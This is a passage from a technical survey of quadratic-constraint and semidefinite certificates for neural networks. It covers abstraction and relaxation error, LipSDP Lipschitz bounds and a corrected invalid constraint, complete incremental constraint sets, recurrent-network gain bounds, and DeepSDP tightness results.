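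For the tanh neuron with the box, the fitted sector and the output bound, the maximum of $y-\alpha x$ is at $(\kappa,\kappa)$, slightly more than 0.2 from the graph. Excluding a ball of radius 0.2 centred at this point therefore keeps the whole graph and lowers $p_Q$ from 0.499 to 0.426. In the earlier proof, the sum of squares $\sigma$ is at least 0.1 times the squared distance from $(\kappa,\kappa)$, so the new constraint can be added with weight 0.1. This lowers the proved bound by $0.1\times0.2^2=0.004$, to 0.495.

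Adding constraints to exclude every ball of radius up to 0.2 that misses the graph makes the description exact, but the bound stays at 0.495. With equal weight on the points $(1.134,\,1.046)$ and $(0.776,\,0.864)$, the box, sector and output constraints all have positive averages, and $y-\alpha x$ averages 0.495. The mean squared distance from the two points to any ball's centre is at least their total variance, 0.0403, which exceeds $0.2^2$, so every ball constraint also holds on average.

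| Added to box, fitted sector and output bound | $p_Q$ | $d_Q$ | Abstraction error | Relaxation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.217 | 0 |
| one ball of radius 0.2 at $(\kappa,\kappa)$ | 0.426 | 0.495 | 0.144 | 0.069 |
| every ball of radius up to 0.2 that misses the graph | 0.283 | 0.495 | 0 | 0.213 |
| every ball that misses the graph | 0.283 | 0.283 | 0 | 0 |

The certified bound barely changes over the first three rows, but nearly all of the gap moves from abstraction error to relaxation error. The two errors are therefore meaningful only for a stated QC family, though for that family they still give practical information. In the first row, only a constraint that removes points from the described set can improve the bound, and the next two rows show that removing points is not enough.

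The last row needs very large balls. Near the graph, the edge of a huge ball is almost a straight line, so its constraint acts almost like a tangent line. For a ball of radius $r$ that touches the curve at $x=0.907$ from above, the constraint implies

$$y-\alpha x\le0.283+\frac{\sqrt{1+\alpha^2}}{2r}\,\|z-z_t\|^2,$$

where $z_t$ is the point of contact. The box and the output bound limit the average of the squared distance to less than 1.72, so a single ball of radius 100 already gives a bound below 0.293.

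A theorem of Kojima and Tunçel explains this behaviour. The points that survive lifting are exactly those that satisfy every convex quadratic inequality in the closed cone that the constraints generate. This cone consists of the constraints' non-negatively weighted sums and the limits of such sums. A constraint to stay outside a ball is not convex, so it has an effect only when combined with constraints that curve the other way. In the tanh example, the sector and output bound had enough curvature to keep the sum convex with a weight of 0.1 on the ball constraint. At the same weight, a larger ball tightens the relaxation more.

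Kojima and Tunçel also show how, in principle, to remove the remaining loss. Their procedure repeatedly adds constraints that hold on the current relaxed set, such as staying inside a ball that contains it, and lifts again. The relaxed sets shrink to the convex hull of the original set. But each round involves a semidefinite program with infinitely many constraints, and one of their examples needs infinitely many rounds and converges extremely slowly.

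### What pre-activation bounds improve

Pre-activation bounds also affect different errors in different families. For tanh, they change the described set. Suppose the neuron's input lies in $[0,2]$, but interval propagation can only prove that it lies in $[0,3]$. The lower slope of the fitted sector falls from 0.482 to $\tanh(3)/3\approx0.332$, and the largest value of $\alpha x-y$ for inputs in $[0,2]$ rises from 0 to 0.301. This increase is entirely abstraction error, and a tighter pre-activation bound removes it.

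With the exact ReLU constraints, by contrast, tighter pre-activation bounds can reduce only relaxation error, though the reduction can be large. For the ACAS Xu networks, Khalife and colleagues replaced interval propagation with a two-step procedure at each hidden layer. They solved semidefinite programs to bound several linear combinations of the neuron outputs, then solved linear programs over the resulting polytope to find the range of each input to the next layer. These ranges were on average 39.3% narrower than the interval bounds at the fifth hidden layer and 61.9% narrower at the sixth. The average width of the interval certified for the first output fell from 128.2 to 93.1, entirely because of lower relaxation error.

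Khalife and colleagues also passed the same neuron bounds to α-CROWN, whose output intervals became about 33% narrower. α-CROWN doesn't use the exact ReLU constraints, and the position of its lines depends on the pre-activation bounds, so tighter bounds reduce its abstraction error.

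## Lipschitz and stability bounds, where exact ReLU constraints can still lose information

The Lipschitz constant of a network is the smallest number $L$ such that

$$\|f(x)-f(x')\|\le L\,\|x-x'\|\qquad\text{for all inputs } x,x' .$$

The Lipschitz constant $L$ limits how far a network's output can move when its input moves, from any starting point. If the correct class leads by a known margin, a bound on $L$ gives a distance within which no change to the input can alter the classification. Quadratic constraints can also prove bounds on $L$, but they then describe the difference between two runs of the network rather than a single run. For ReLU, the standard constraints on these differences are exact. Abstraction error can still occur because the same difference can come from different starting points.

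### The LipSDP inequality

Run a network with one hidden layer on two inputs, and write $\delta x$, $\delta t$ and $\delta y$ for the differences between the two inputs, the two vectors of neuron inputs and the two vectors of neuron outputs. The bias cancels, so $\delta t=W^0\delta x$, and the output changes by $W^1\delta y$. An incremental QC is a symmetric matrix $M$ such that

$$\begin{bmatrix}\delta t\\ \delta y\end{bmatrix}^\top M\begin{bmatrix}\delta t\\ \delta y\end{bmatrix}\ge0$$

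for every pair of inputs to the activation layer. The slope constraint supplies one for each neuron. If the activation has slopes between 0 and 1, then $\delta y_i(\delta t_i-\delta y_i)\ge0$.

Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, turned these constraints into a semidefinite program called LipSDP. Give neuron $i$ the weight $\lambda_i\ge0$ and put the weights on the diagonal of a matrix $T$. For one hidden layer, the program minimises $\rho$ subject to

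$$\begin{bmatrix}-\rho I&W^{0\top}T\\ TW^0&-2T+W^{1\top}W^1\end{bmatrix}\preceq0 .$$

Multiplying by $(\delta x,\delta y)$ on both sides gives

$$-\rho\|\delta x\|^2+2\sum_i\lambda_i\,\delta y_i(\delta t_i-\delta y_i)+\|W^1\delta y\|^2\le0 .$$

The sum is non-negative, so $\|W^1\delta y\|^2\le\rho\|\delta x\|^2$, and $\sqrt\rho$ bounds the Lipschitz constant. In this section, $p^*$ is the true Lipschitz constant, $p_Q$ is the largest ratio $\|W^1\delta y\|/\|\delta x\|$ over the described set, and $d_Q$ is the smallest $\sqrt\rho$.

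### What a difference leaves out

The slope constraints admit exactly the pairs $(\delta t,\delta y)$ of input and output differences that a layer of ReLU neurons can produce. Suppose a neuron's input rises by $\delta t_i>0$. For any $\theta$ between 0 and 1, if the input starts at $-(1-\theta)\delta t_i$, it ends at $\theta\,\delta t_i$, and the output rises by exactly $\theta\,\delta t_i$. Reversing the two ends covers a falling input. Each neuron can have its own starting point, so the argument extends to the whole layer.

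In a network, however, the neurons cannot choose their starting points independently, because all of them depend on the same $x$. The described set ignores this dependence. It allows $\delta y=DW^0\delta x$ for any diagonal matrix $D$ with entries between 0 and 1, so

$$p_Q=\max_{D}\ \|W^1DW^0\| ,$$

where the norm of a matrix is its largest singular value. This norm is a convex function of $D$, so the maximum occurs where every entry is 0 or 1, which means that every neuron is either inactive or active. The network itself is linear on each region of inputs with a fixed activation pattern. Its Lipschitz constant $p^*$ is therefore the same maximum over the patterns that hold throughout some open region of inputs. A pattern that occurs only on a boundary, where a neuron's input is exactly zero, does not count.

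The two maxima agree when $W^0$ has full row rank, because $W^0x+b^0$ can then take any value and every activation pattern occurs on an open region. Full row rank requires at least as many input dimensions as hidden neurons. In a deeper network, this condition covers only the first layer, so later layers can still have activation patterns that no input produces.

Wang, Prakriya and Jha (2022), in *A Quantitative Geometric Approach to Neural-Network Smoothness*, call $p_Q$ the formal global Lipschitz constant. They explain that it can exceed the true Lipschitz constant because some activation patterns are unreachable, and that the biases determine which patterns occur. LipSDP contains no biases, so its bound has to hold for every choice of biases. $p_Q$ is the largest Lipschitz constant that any choice of biases gives with the same weights, because suitable biases produce any chosen pattern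 near $x=0$.

Neither quantity is easy to compute. According to Wang and colleagues, Scaman and Virmaux proved that computing $p_Q$ is NP-hard even for one hidden layer. For $p^*$, *APX-Hardness of Computing Lipschitz Constants for Multi-Parametric Quadratic Programs* (2026) reduces MAX-2SAT, an optimisation problem about Boolean formulas, to computing the Lipschitz constant of a ReLU network with a single input. The reduction requires more than one hidden layer, because a network with one input and one hidden layer of $n$ neurons computes a function with at most $n+1$ linear pieces, and comparing their slopes gives the Lipschitz constant.

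### A network that computes the identity

The loss is easiest to see in the network

$$f(x)=\max(0,x)-\max(0,-x)=x ,$$

whose Lipschitz constant is 1. Its weights are $W^0=(1,-1)^\top$ and $W^1=(1,-1)$, and $W^0$ has two rows but rank one. With both neurons active, $W^1W^0=2$, so $p_Q=2$. No open region of inputs has both neurons active, because $x$ and $-x$ cannot both be positive.

LipSDP also returns 2, with $T=2I$ and $\rho=4$. Writing $a$ and $b$ for the two output differences, the proof is

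$$4\,\delta x^2-(a-b)^2=4a(\delta x-a)+4b(-\delta x-b)+(2\,\delta x-a+b)^2+2(a+b)^2 .$$

Every term on the right is non-negative. Hence $d_Q=p_Q=2$, the abstraction error is 1 and the relaxation error is 0.

No other incremental QC on the ReLU layer can improve this bound. When the neuron inputs move from $(0,1)$ to $(1,0)$, the neuron inputs and outputs both change by $(1,-1)$, so the network's output changes by 2 for $\delta x=1$. Every valid incremental QC must hold for this change because actual ReLU inputs produce it. No two inputs to the identity network produce it, but a network with the same weights but biases of 1 does when $x$ moves from $-\tfrac12$ to $\tfrac12$. That network computes $\max(0,x+1)-\max(0,1-x)$, which equals $2x$ between $-1$ and 1.

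The ReLU constraints on a single run do contain the missing information. Let $y_1,y_2$ be the two outputs, and let $r_1=y_1-x$ and $r_2=y_2+x$ be the amounts by which they exceed their inputs. Then

$$(y_1-y_2-x)^2=y_1r_1+y_2r_2-y_1y_2-r_1r_2 .$$

The first two products on the right are zero for ReLU and the last two are non-negative, so the square must be zero and $f(x)=x$. A certificate that imposes these constraints on both runs, instead of only on their difference, proves a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it needs variables for both runs.

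Other methods also keep the starting point. *Semialgebraic Optimization for Lipschitz Constants of ReLU Networks* (Chen, Magron and colleagues, 2020) describes the derivative of each ReLU with polynomial constraints and bounds the global or local Lipschitz constant with a hierarchy of semidefinite programs. *Local Lipschitz Constant Computation of ReLU-FNNs* (2023) bounds the constant near a given input and includes a test that can confirm the bound is exact.

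The way a function is written as a ReLU network affects the loss as well. The MaxMin activation returns the larger of two inputs followed by the smaller, and its Lipschitz constant is 1. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (2024) rewrites it as a ReLU network with a skip connection and reports that LipSDP fails to recover this constant. MaxMin does not force the failure. With $w=\max(0,x_1-x_2)$, the outputs are $x_2+w$ and $x_1-w$, and the squared length of their change is

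$$\|\delta x\|^2-2\,\delta w\,(\delta x_1-\delta x_2-\delta w) .$$

The slope constraint on this one neuron proves the constant 1 immediately.

### A constraint that was not valid

The ordering $p^*\le p_Q\le d_Q$ depends on every constraint holding for every signal the network can produce. If one constraint fails, the set the constraints describe may exclude the worst case, so a smaller bound may not be valid.

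LipSDP originally contained such a constraint. Besides the slope constraint on each neuron, Fazlyab and colleagues allowed a constraint on each pair of neurons,

$$(\delta y_i-\delta y_j)\big((\delta t_i-\delta t_j)-(\delta y_i-\delta y_j)\big)\ge0 ,$$

which corresponds to off-diagonal entries in $T$. Without the $\delta$s this is the valid two-point slope constraint, which compares two points on one graph. Differences are not points on that graph. Let one ReLU's input go from 0 to 1 and another's from $-1$ to 0. The input change is $(1,1)$ and the output change is $(1,0)$, and the left-hand side is $1\cdot(0-1)=-1$.

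Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, published the correction. One of their counterexamples is a network with two tanh neurons that approximates a cosine:

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-\tfrac12 .$$

The network's slope at $x=-1$ is 0.93. Its weights are $W^0=(-1,-1)^\top$ and $W^1=(-1,1)$. With only the pair constraint, at weight 1, $T$ has rows $(1,-1)$ and $(-1,1)$. Then $TW^0=0$ and $W^{1\top}W^1=T$, so the LipSDP matrix has diagonal blocks $-\rho$ and $-T$ and zeros elsewhere. It satisfies the inequality for every $\rho>0$, which would falsely certify that the function is constant. Both neurons have the same input change, so the invalid constraint forces their output changes to be equal, and these cancel in the network's output. Here $p_Q=0$ is smaller than $p^*$, so the abstraction error is negative.

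Pauli and colleagues restore the theorem by requiring $T$ to be diagonal. Later papers, including *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) and *A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* (2025), have adopted this version. *Lipschitz constant estimation for 1D convolutional neural networks* (2022) connects the error to an older result of Kulkarni and Safonov that, when weights couple different channels, only linear operations preserve this kind of constraint.

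The mistake also changes how to read the original experiments. In the LipSDP paper, Fazlyab and colleagues reported that the version with all the pair constraints came very close to a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. This would show that both errors are small if the constraint family were valid. Because the family is invalid, the computed number need not be an upper bound, so its closeness to the lower bound is not evidence that either error is small.

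### How much the slope constraints lose in the relaxation

For one hidden layer and a single output, Wang and colleagues prove that LipSDP with diagonal $T$ is the dual of a standard semidefinite relaxation of $p_Q$, and that $d_Q$ is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.253$ times $p_Q$. The relaxation error is therefore at most about 25% of $p_Q$. This guarantee does not cover abstraction error, which doubled the bound for the identity.

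Their experiments on networks trained to recognise handwritten digits measure input changes by the largest change in any pixel. For 16 hidden neurons, trying every activation pattern gave $p_Q=175.24$, and sampling 200,000 inputs found a gradient with the same value. Sampling cannot overestimate $p^*$, and $p^*$ cannot exceed $p_Q$, so $p^*=p_Q$ and the abstraction error is zero. The semidefinite program gave 185.18, so the relaxation error is 9.94.

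With 256 hidden neurons, the program gave 425.04 and sampling found 306.98, and trying every pattern took too long. The images have 784 pixels, so $W^0$ has full row rank unless its weights are degenerate, and the abstraction error is again zero. The gap of 118 comes from relaxation error and from sampling falling short of the true value, but these numbers are not enough to separate the two.

### The complete set of incremental constraints

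Valid constraints on pairs of neurons do exist. Vahedi Noori and colleagues, who found the complete set of constant-free constraints on ReLU signals, also found the complete set for differences. They treat the two runs of an $n$-neuron layer as one layer of $2n$ neurons and apply their earlier theorem. With $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ as the diagonal sign matrices of the two runs, $M$ is an incremental QC for ReLU if and only if

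$$\begin{bmatrix}\Delta_1&-\Delta_2\\ \tfrac12(I+\Delta_1)&-\tfrac12(I+\Delta_2)\end{bmatrix}^\top M\begin{bmatrix}\Delta_1&-\Delta_2\\ \tfrac12(I+\Delta_1)&-\tfrac12(I+\Delta_2)\end{bmatrix}$$

is copositive for all $4^n$ choices of signs.

Because the slope constraint is exact, a shorter test is enough. ReLU can produce the difference $(\delta t,\delta y)$ exactly when, for every $i$, $\delta y_i$ and $\delta t_i-\delta y_i$ do not have opposite signs. The test therefore needs only one copositivity condition for each sign pattern of $\delta t$. Flipping every sign gives the same condition, so $2^{n-1}$ conditions are enough. For the same reason, every incremental QC that ReLU satisfies also holds for any activation with slopes between 0 and 1, including tanh.

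Everything in the complete set beyond the slope constraints is redundant, since those constraints already describe the differences exactly. The additions can bring the bound all the way down to $p_Q$, as a short argument shows. Suppose $W^0$ has full row rank. Every $\delta x$ that produces $\delta t$ satisfies $\|\delta x\|^2\ge\delta t^\top(W^0W^{0\top})^{-1}\delta t$, with equality for the shortest one. The claim to prove is therefore

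$$\rho\,\delta t^\top(W^0W^{0\top})^{-1}\delta t-\|W^1\delta y\|^2\ge0 ,$$

which is a quadratic form in $\delta t$ and $\delta y$. For $\rho\ge p_Q^2$ it holds for every difference of the ReLU layer, so it is itself a member of the complete set, and using it with weight 1 proves the bound. For other weight matrices and deeper networks, adding a large multiple of the squares of the network's linear equations gives the same result for every $\rho>p_Q^2$. The difficulty has moved into checking copositivity.

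Vahedi Noori and colleagues also extract a smaller family that takes less computation. For any two neurons,

$$(\delta t_1-\delta t_2)^2+2\,\delta y_1\delta y_2\ge0 .$$

If the two inputs move in the same direction, so do the outputs, and $\delta y_1\delta y_2$ is non-negative. If they move in opposite directions, $\delta y_1\delta y_2\ge\delta t_1\delta t_2$, and the left-hand side is at least $\delta t_1^2+\delta t_2^2$. The S-procedure cannot derive this inequality from the slope constraints. When both neurons have the same input change $\delta t$, the slope constraints allow a moment matrix in which the average of $\delta y_1\delta y_2$ is $-\tfrac18$ of the average of $\delta t^2$. The new constraint excludes this matrix.

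They tested all three families on a network with three inputs, two hidden layers (the first with two neurons, the second with one), and two outputs. The first row of $W^0$ is $(-0.575,\,0.42,\,0.05)$ and the second is $(-0.73,\,0.2,\,-1.02)$. The single row of $W^1$ is $(1.12,\,-0.63)$, and the single column of $W^2$ has entries $-0.7$ and $-1.3$.

The slope constraints gave a bound of 1.2528. Adding the new pair constraints left it at 1.2528, and the complete set lowered it to 1.1817. The largest ratio among ten million random pairs of inputs was also 1.1817.

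The complete set removed a relaxation error of 0.0711. The abstraction error was already zero, as a hand calculation shows. When the neuron in the second hidden layer is active, the first layer has three non-trivial activation patterns. The norm of the resulting matrix is 1.1804 when only neuron 1 is active, 1.1815 when only neuron 2 is, and 1.1817 when both are, so $p_Q=1.1817$. Some open region of inputs activates all three neurons whatever the biases are, because $W^0$ has full row rank and a large output from neuron 1 makes the second-layer neuron's input positive. Hence $p^*=p_Q$.

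The three patterns have almost equal norms because the contributions of the two first-layer neurons have nearly the same length, $\ell$, and point almost exactly 120° apart. In the symmetric case, write each neuron's slope as $\tfrac12(1+s_i)$, where $s_i$ is 1 for an active neuron and $-1$ for an inactive one. The squared norm is then

$$\tfrac14\,\ell^2\,(3+s_1+s_2-s_1s_2),$$

which is $\ell^2$ for all three patterns. The semidefinite program replaces 1, $s_1$ and $s_2$ by unit vectors $e$, $v_1$ and $v_2$, and the products by dot products. Since $\|v_1+v_2-e\|^2\ge0$, the sum $e\cdot v_1+e\cdot v_2-v_1\cdot v_2$ is at most $\tfrac32$, and vectors 60° apart reach this value. The squared norm rises to $\tfrac98\ell^2$, so the bound is too large by a factor of $\sqrt{9/8}\approx1.061$. The reported bounds differ by a factor of 1.060.

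The pair constraint does not help because this solution already satisfies it. For the two first-layer neurons, with $\|\delta x\|^2$ averaging 1, the square averages about 0.61 and twice the product averages about $-0.34$. The other two pairs also satisfy their constraints. For a network of only three neurons, the computation took 0.3 seconds with the slope constraints and 3.6 seconds with the complete set.

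| Network | Constraints on differences | $p^*$ | $p_Q$ | $d_Q$ | Abstraction error | Relaxation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $f(x)=x$ | slope | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| $f(x)=x$ | complete set | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| three neurons | slope | 1.1817 | 1.1817 | 1.2528 | 0 | 0.0711 |
| three neurons | slope, new pair constraints | 1.1817 | 1.1817 | 1.2528 | 0 | 0.0711 |
| three neurons | complete set | 1.1817 | 1.1817 | 1.1817 | 0 | 0 |
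| digits, 16 neurons, largest pixel change | slope | 175.24 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 0 | 9.94 |

### Recurrent networks and the storage function

A recurrent network feeds its neuron outputs back into its state, so the effect of a disturbance can persist. Let $x(k)$ be the state, $v(k)$ the neuron inputs, $w(k)=\Phi(v(k))$ the neuron outputs, $d(k)$ the disturbance and $e(k)$ the output. The network is stable if its state returns to zero without a disturbance. Its gain measures how large the total output can become relative to the disturbance, and is the smallest $\gamma$ such that $\|e\|\le\gamma\|d\|$, where each norm covers the whole sequence over time.

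A certificate for this problem has to choose a storage function as well as weights on the constraints. The usual choice is $V(x)=x^\top Px$ with $P\succeq0$. Let $z(k)$ be the vector that stacks $v(k)$ on top of $w(k)$. The semidefinite program looks for $P$ and a valid constraint $M$ such that, for all $x$, $w$ and $d$ that are not all zero,

$$V(x(k+1))-V(x(k))+\|e(k)\|^2-\gamma^2\|d(k)\|^2+z(k)^\top M\,z(k)<0 .$$

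The term with $M$ is non-negative on real signals, so dropping it preserves the inequality. When we sum over time, the differences of $V$ telescope, which gives $\|e\|\le\gamma\|d\|$ if the network starts at rest.

The storage function is a third source of loss, besides abstraction and relaxation, that can separate the certified gain from the true one. Even with an exact description of ReLU, a stable network may have no quadratic $V$ that proves its stability.

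Vahedi Noori and colleagues test a system with four states and four ReLU neurons, in which a factor $\alpha$ scales the effect of the neurons. At $\alpha=0$ the system is linear, and every family they tried gives its exact gain of 39.8, because quadratic storage functions are exact for linear systems. For larger $\alpha$ they compare the complete set with the smaller family that needs only one copositivity condition. The smaller family gives larger bounds and proves nothing from $\alpha=0.699$ onwards, while the complete set proves stability up to $\alpha\approx1.1016$. Computing bounds for 20 values of $\alpha$ between 0 and 0.6 took 17.5 seconds with the smaller family and 22.1 seconds with the complete set.

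All of that difference is relaxation error, since both families describe the same points. The result for the complete set has neither abstraction error nor relaxation error. The set it describes includes flipped ReLU, but this causes no abstraction error because the inequality has no constant or linear terms and so takes the same value at a point and at its negative. To see that there is no relaxation error, suppose that some $P$ and $\gamma$ satisfy the inequality without $M$ for all real ReLU signals. For each pair $(v,w)$, the maximum of the left-hand side over the states and disturbances that produce it is a quadratic form in $(v,w)$. This form is negative on the ReLU graph, so its negative is a valid constraint and belongs to the complete set. The S-procedure therefore succeeds whenever a quadratic storage function exists. With four neurons, the sufficient condition that the program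 uses in place of copositivity is also exact.

Up to solver accuracy, no quadratic function of the state proves a finite gain beyond $\alpha\approx1.1016$. The network may remain stable there, but Vahedi Noori and colleagues do not locate the true limit, so the loss from using a quadratic storage function is unknown.

A second example shows how large the combined loss can be. In their 2026 paper on recurrent networks, Vahedi Noori and colleagues add a memory of the last $N$ neuron inputs and outputs, so the storage function depends on these past values as well as the state, and the constraints can link neurons at different times. For comparison, they also combine $N+1$ consecutive time steps into one and apply constraints without memory. The table gives their bounds on the gain of a two-neuron system.

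| Constraints | $N=0$ | $N=1$ | $N=2$ | $N=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, with memory | 4.017 | 1.554 | 1.300 | 1.136 |
| ReLU, combined time steps | 4.017 | 3.761 | 3.410 | 2.357 |
| slope only, with memory | 14.22 | 1.787 | 1.698 | 1.698 |
| slope only, combined time steps | 14.22 | 8.910 | 6.473 | 3.308 |

The true gain is at least 1. The disturbance enters the first neuron's input directly, and that neuron's output is the system's output, so a single pulse of size 1 produces an output of at least the same size. The gain therefore lies between 1 and 1.136, and the original bound of 4.017 overestimates it by at least 2.88. Adding memory enlarges both the storage function and the QC family, so we can't tell from these numbers how much each contributed to the improvement. The QC family at $N=0$ is also smaller than the complete set, so we don't know how far the bound of 4.017 would fall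 with better constraints and no memory.

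## Measuring relaxation error on ReLU networks against exact solvers

Relaxation error is easiest to measure on ReLU networks whose inputs lie in a box. With the exact quadratic constraints, $p_Q=p^*$, so the certified bound minus the optimum from a mixed-integer solver is entirely relaxation error.

The mixed-integer solver must run to completion to give the exact relaxation error. If it stops early, it returns a lower bound on $p^*$, which is the output at the best input it has found, and an upper bound proved by its search. Subtracting each bound from $d_Q$ gives a range that contains the relaxation error. An adversarial attack, which searches for a bad input by gradient steps, gives only a lower bound on $p^*$, so comparing a certificate with an attack can overstate the relaxation error but never understate it.

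### The DeepSDP measurements

Fazlyab and colleagues made this comparison when they introduced DeepSDP. For each depth from one to five hidden layers, they generated 100 networks with ten inputs and one output, drawing all weights and biases from a normal distribution. Each input coordinate ranged within 0.2 of 1. They bounded the largest output with a mixed-integer program, DeepSDP, the earlier semidefinite program of Raghunathan and colleagues, and a linear program that replaces each ReLU with a triangle. The table shows the averages.

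| Hidden layers | Linear program | Earlier semidefinite program | DeepSDP | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.81 | 1.13 | 1.12 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 7.62 | 2.74 | 2.52 | 2.04 |
| 3 | 50.60 | 12.21 | 11.08 | not reported |
| 4 | 368.65 | 54.15 | 47.74 | not reported |
| 5 | 3004.9 | 266.3 | 218.8 | not reported |

With one hidden layer, DeepSDP's average relaxation error is 0.05, about 5% of the exact value. With two hidden layers, it is 0.48, or 24%. The earlier program's errors are 0.06 and 0.70. Both programs describe ReLU exactly, so the difference between their errors is relaxation error that DeepSDP's redundant constraints remove. That difference is about the size of the rounding error with one hidden layer and 0.22 with two.

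If the linear program is solved to optimality, it has no relaxation error, and its gaps of 0.74 and 5.58 are abstraction error from the triangles. However, the method that supplied this linear program gets fast bounds from weak duality and does not necessarily solve the program to optimality, so part of the gap may come from an incomplete solution.

Beyond two layers, the table has no exact values, so the relaxation error is unknown. DeepSDP's average bound grows more than fourfold with each added layer, but the true worst case also grows with depth, and the table doesn't show how much of the increase is relaxation error. It gives a lower bound only for the earlier program's error. Because DeepSDP's bound is at least $p^*$, the earlier program's relaxation error is at least the gap between the two bounds, which averages 1.13 at three layers, 6.41 at four and 47.5 at five.

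For networks with two inputs, a fine search over the input square can replace the exact solver. Fazlyab and colleagues did this for networks with one to four hidden layers of 100 neurons each. They report that DeepSDP's certified polygon around the set of outputs was tighter than the earlier program's, especially for deeper networks. They show this in drawings and give no numerical gaps.

All these averages come from random networks and a single box size. An average bound gives most weight to the networks with the largest outputs, so the 24% at two layers may not be typical of individual networks. Trained networks would be a better test, but the two solvers fail on them for different reasons. A mixed-integer solver slows down with the number of neurons that can switch, and a semidefinite solver with the total number of variables. DeepSDP's average time rose from 0.82 seconds with one hidden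 layer to 165 with five, and the earlier program's from 0.55 to 208. Chiu and Zhang (2023) point out in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* that a digit classifier with a single layer of 200 neurons already needs a matrix with 986 rows, which is near the limit of general-purpose solvers. Relaxation error can be measured by subtraction only where both solvers finish, which so far has meant small networks, including those in the ablation study by Brown and colleagues.

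### Why one layer can be exact

The jump in error between one and two layers has a geometric explanation. Richard Zhang's *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples* studies the attacker's problem of finding the smallest change to an input $\hat x$ that makes the network misclassify it. Misclassification means that the last layer of hidden outputs, $f(x)$, lies in a half-space. The analysis replaces the half-space by a ball of radius $\rho$ around a target $\hat z$:

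$$\min_x\ \|x-\hat x\|\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|f(x)-\hat z\|\le\rho .$$

This is the least-squares version of the attack. As $\rho$ grows and the centre moves away at the same rate, the ball approaches the half-space. Any solution with a finite ball inside the half-space is a successful attack, though perhaps not the smallest. The problem is a minimisation, so the semidefinite program gives a lower bound on the distance, and the relaxation error is $p^*-d_Q$.

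Take one neuron, $f(x)=\max(0,x)$, with a target $\hat z>\rho$ and a starting point $\hat x$ below $\hat z-\rho$. In the vector picture, with $\mathbf x$ for the input and $\mathbf z$ for the output, the sector constraint places $\mathbf z$ in the ball that has $\mathbf x$ as a diameter. The target places it in the ball of radius $\rho$ around $\hat ze$, where $e$ is again the vector for the constant 1. The two balls meet exactly when the distance between their centres is at most the sum of their radii, which means

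$$\|\mathbf x-2\hat ze\|-\|\mathbf x\|\le2\rho .$$

Equality holds at the points whose distance from $2\hat ze$ exceeds their distance from the origin by $2\rho$. These points form one branch of a hyperbola, which curves around the origin and has its tip at $(\hat z-\rho)e$. The relaxed problem is to find the point nearest to $\hat xe$ on this branch or beyond it. The tip is the true answer, because the ReLU reaches the target ball at $x=\hat z-\rho$. The relaxation is therefore exact if and only if the nearest point is the tip.

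Whether it is depends on how sharply the branch bends. From a point on the axis, the tip is nearest if it is no further away than the branch's radius of curvature there, which is $(\hat z^2-\rho^2)/\rho$. This gives the condition

$$\hat z-\hat x\le\frac{\hat z^2}\rho .$$

From further away, the sides of the branch are closer than the tip. Zhang proves the condition with the S-lemma, which applies because only one quadratic constraint matters. The condition requires strict inequality so that the solution is unique. If $\rho\ge\hat z$, the output 0 is allowed, the hyperbola disappears and the relaxation is exact again. For $\hat x=-1$ and $\hat z=1$, the relaxation is exact when $\rho\le\tfrac12$ or $\rho\ge1$ and loose in between.

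At $\rho=0.8$ the true distance is 1.2 and the certified distance is 1.039. The optimal moment matrix averages two input-output pairs, roughly $(0.47,\,0.49)$ and $(-1.03,\,-0.01)$. The first pair's output is well above the required 0.2, and the second pair's input is close to $\hat x$. The squared distances of the two outputs from the target output average $0.8^2$, so the target constraint holds on average. The squared distances of the two inputs from $\hat x$ average 1.08, which is less than $1.2^2$.

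For a whole layer, $f(x)=\operatorname{ReLU}(Wx)$, the relaxation has to handle one hyperbola per neuron. Several quadratic constraints make the S-procedure lossy, so the theorem gives only sufficient conditions. One of them, $\rho\ge\|f(\hat x)-\hat z\|$, is trivial, because the starting point already meets the target and the distance is zero. The other condition is

$$\rho<\frac{\hat z_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\quad\text{and}\quad\|W\hat x-\hat z\|_\infty<\frac{\hat z_{\min}^2}{2\rho\kappa},\qquad\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty ,$$

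where $\hat z_{\min}$ is the smallest entry of the target. It requires $WW^\top$ to be invertible, so the layer cannot have more neurons than inputs. Since $\kappa\ge1$, it also keeps $\rho$ below $\hat z_{\min}/4$, and then every output in the target ball is positive. Every neuron must therefore be active, and the original problem reduces to a convex one with $f(x)=Wx$. The theorem proves that the semidefinite program recovers the answer without knowing which neurons are active, but it says nothing about problems in which the attacker has to choose between active and inactive neurons.

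### What a second layer changes

Passing the output through a second ReLU gives the network $\max(0,\max(0,x))$, which computes the same function as before, so $p^*$ does not change. The exact constraints still describe the network, so any additional loss is relaxation error.

The second neuron's target constraint now acts on the first neuron's output $\mathbf z$ through a hyperbola, where a single layer has a ball. For $\hat x<0$ and a vector $\mathbf z$ at angle $\theta$ to $e$, the nearest allowed $\mathbf x$ lies at distance

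$$\|\mathbf z\|+|\hat x|\cos\theta .$$

Tilting $\mathbf z$ away from $e$ lowers the second term, so the relaxation is exact only if tilting lengthens $\mathbf z$ enough to cancel the saving. On the ball's surface, the length grows quickly with the angle, and the relaxation is exact when $|\hat x|\le\hat z(\hat z-\rho)/\rho$, which is the one-layer condition rewritten. On the hyperbola the length is

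$$\|\mathbf z\|=\frac{\hat z^2-\rho^2}{\rho+\hat z\cos\theta},$$

which grows slowly, and exactness requires $|\hat x|\le\hat z(\hat z-\rho)/(\hat z+\rho)$. With $\hat x=-1$ and $\hat z=1$, the two-layer relaxation is loose for every $\rho$ between 0 and 1.

| Radius $\rho$ | True distance | Certified, one ReLU | Certified, two ReLUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.760 |
| 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.433 |
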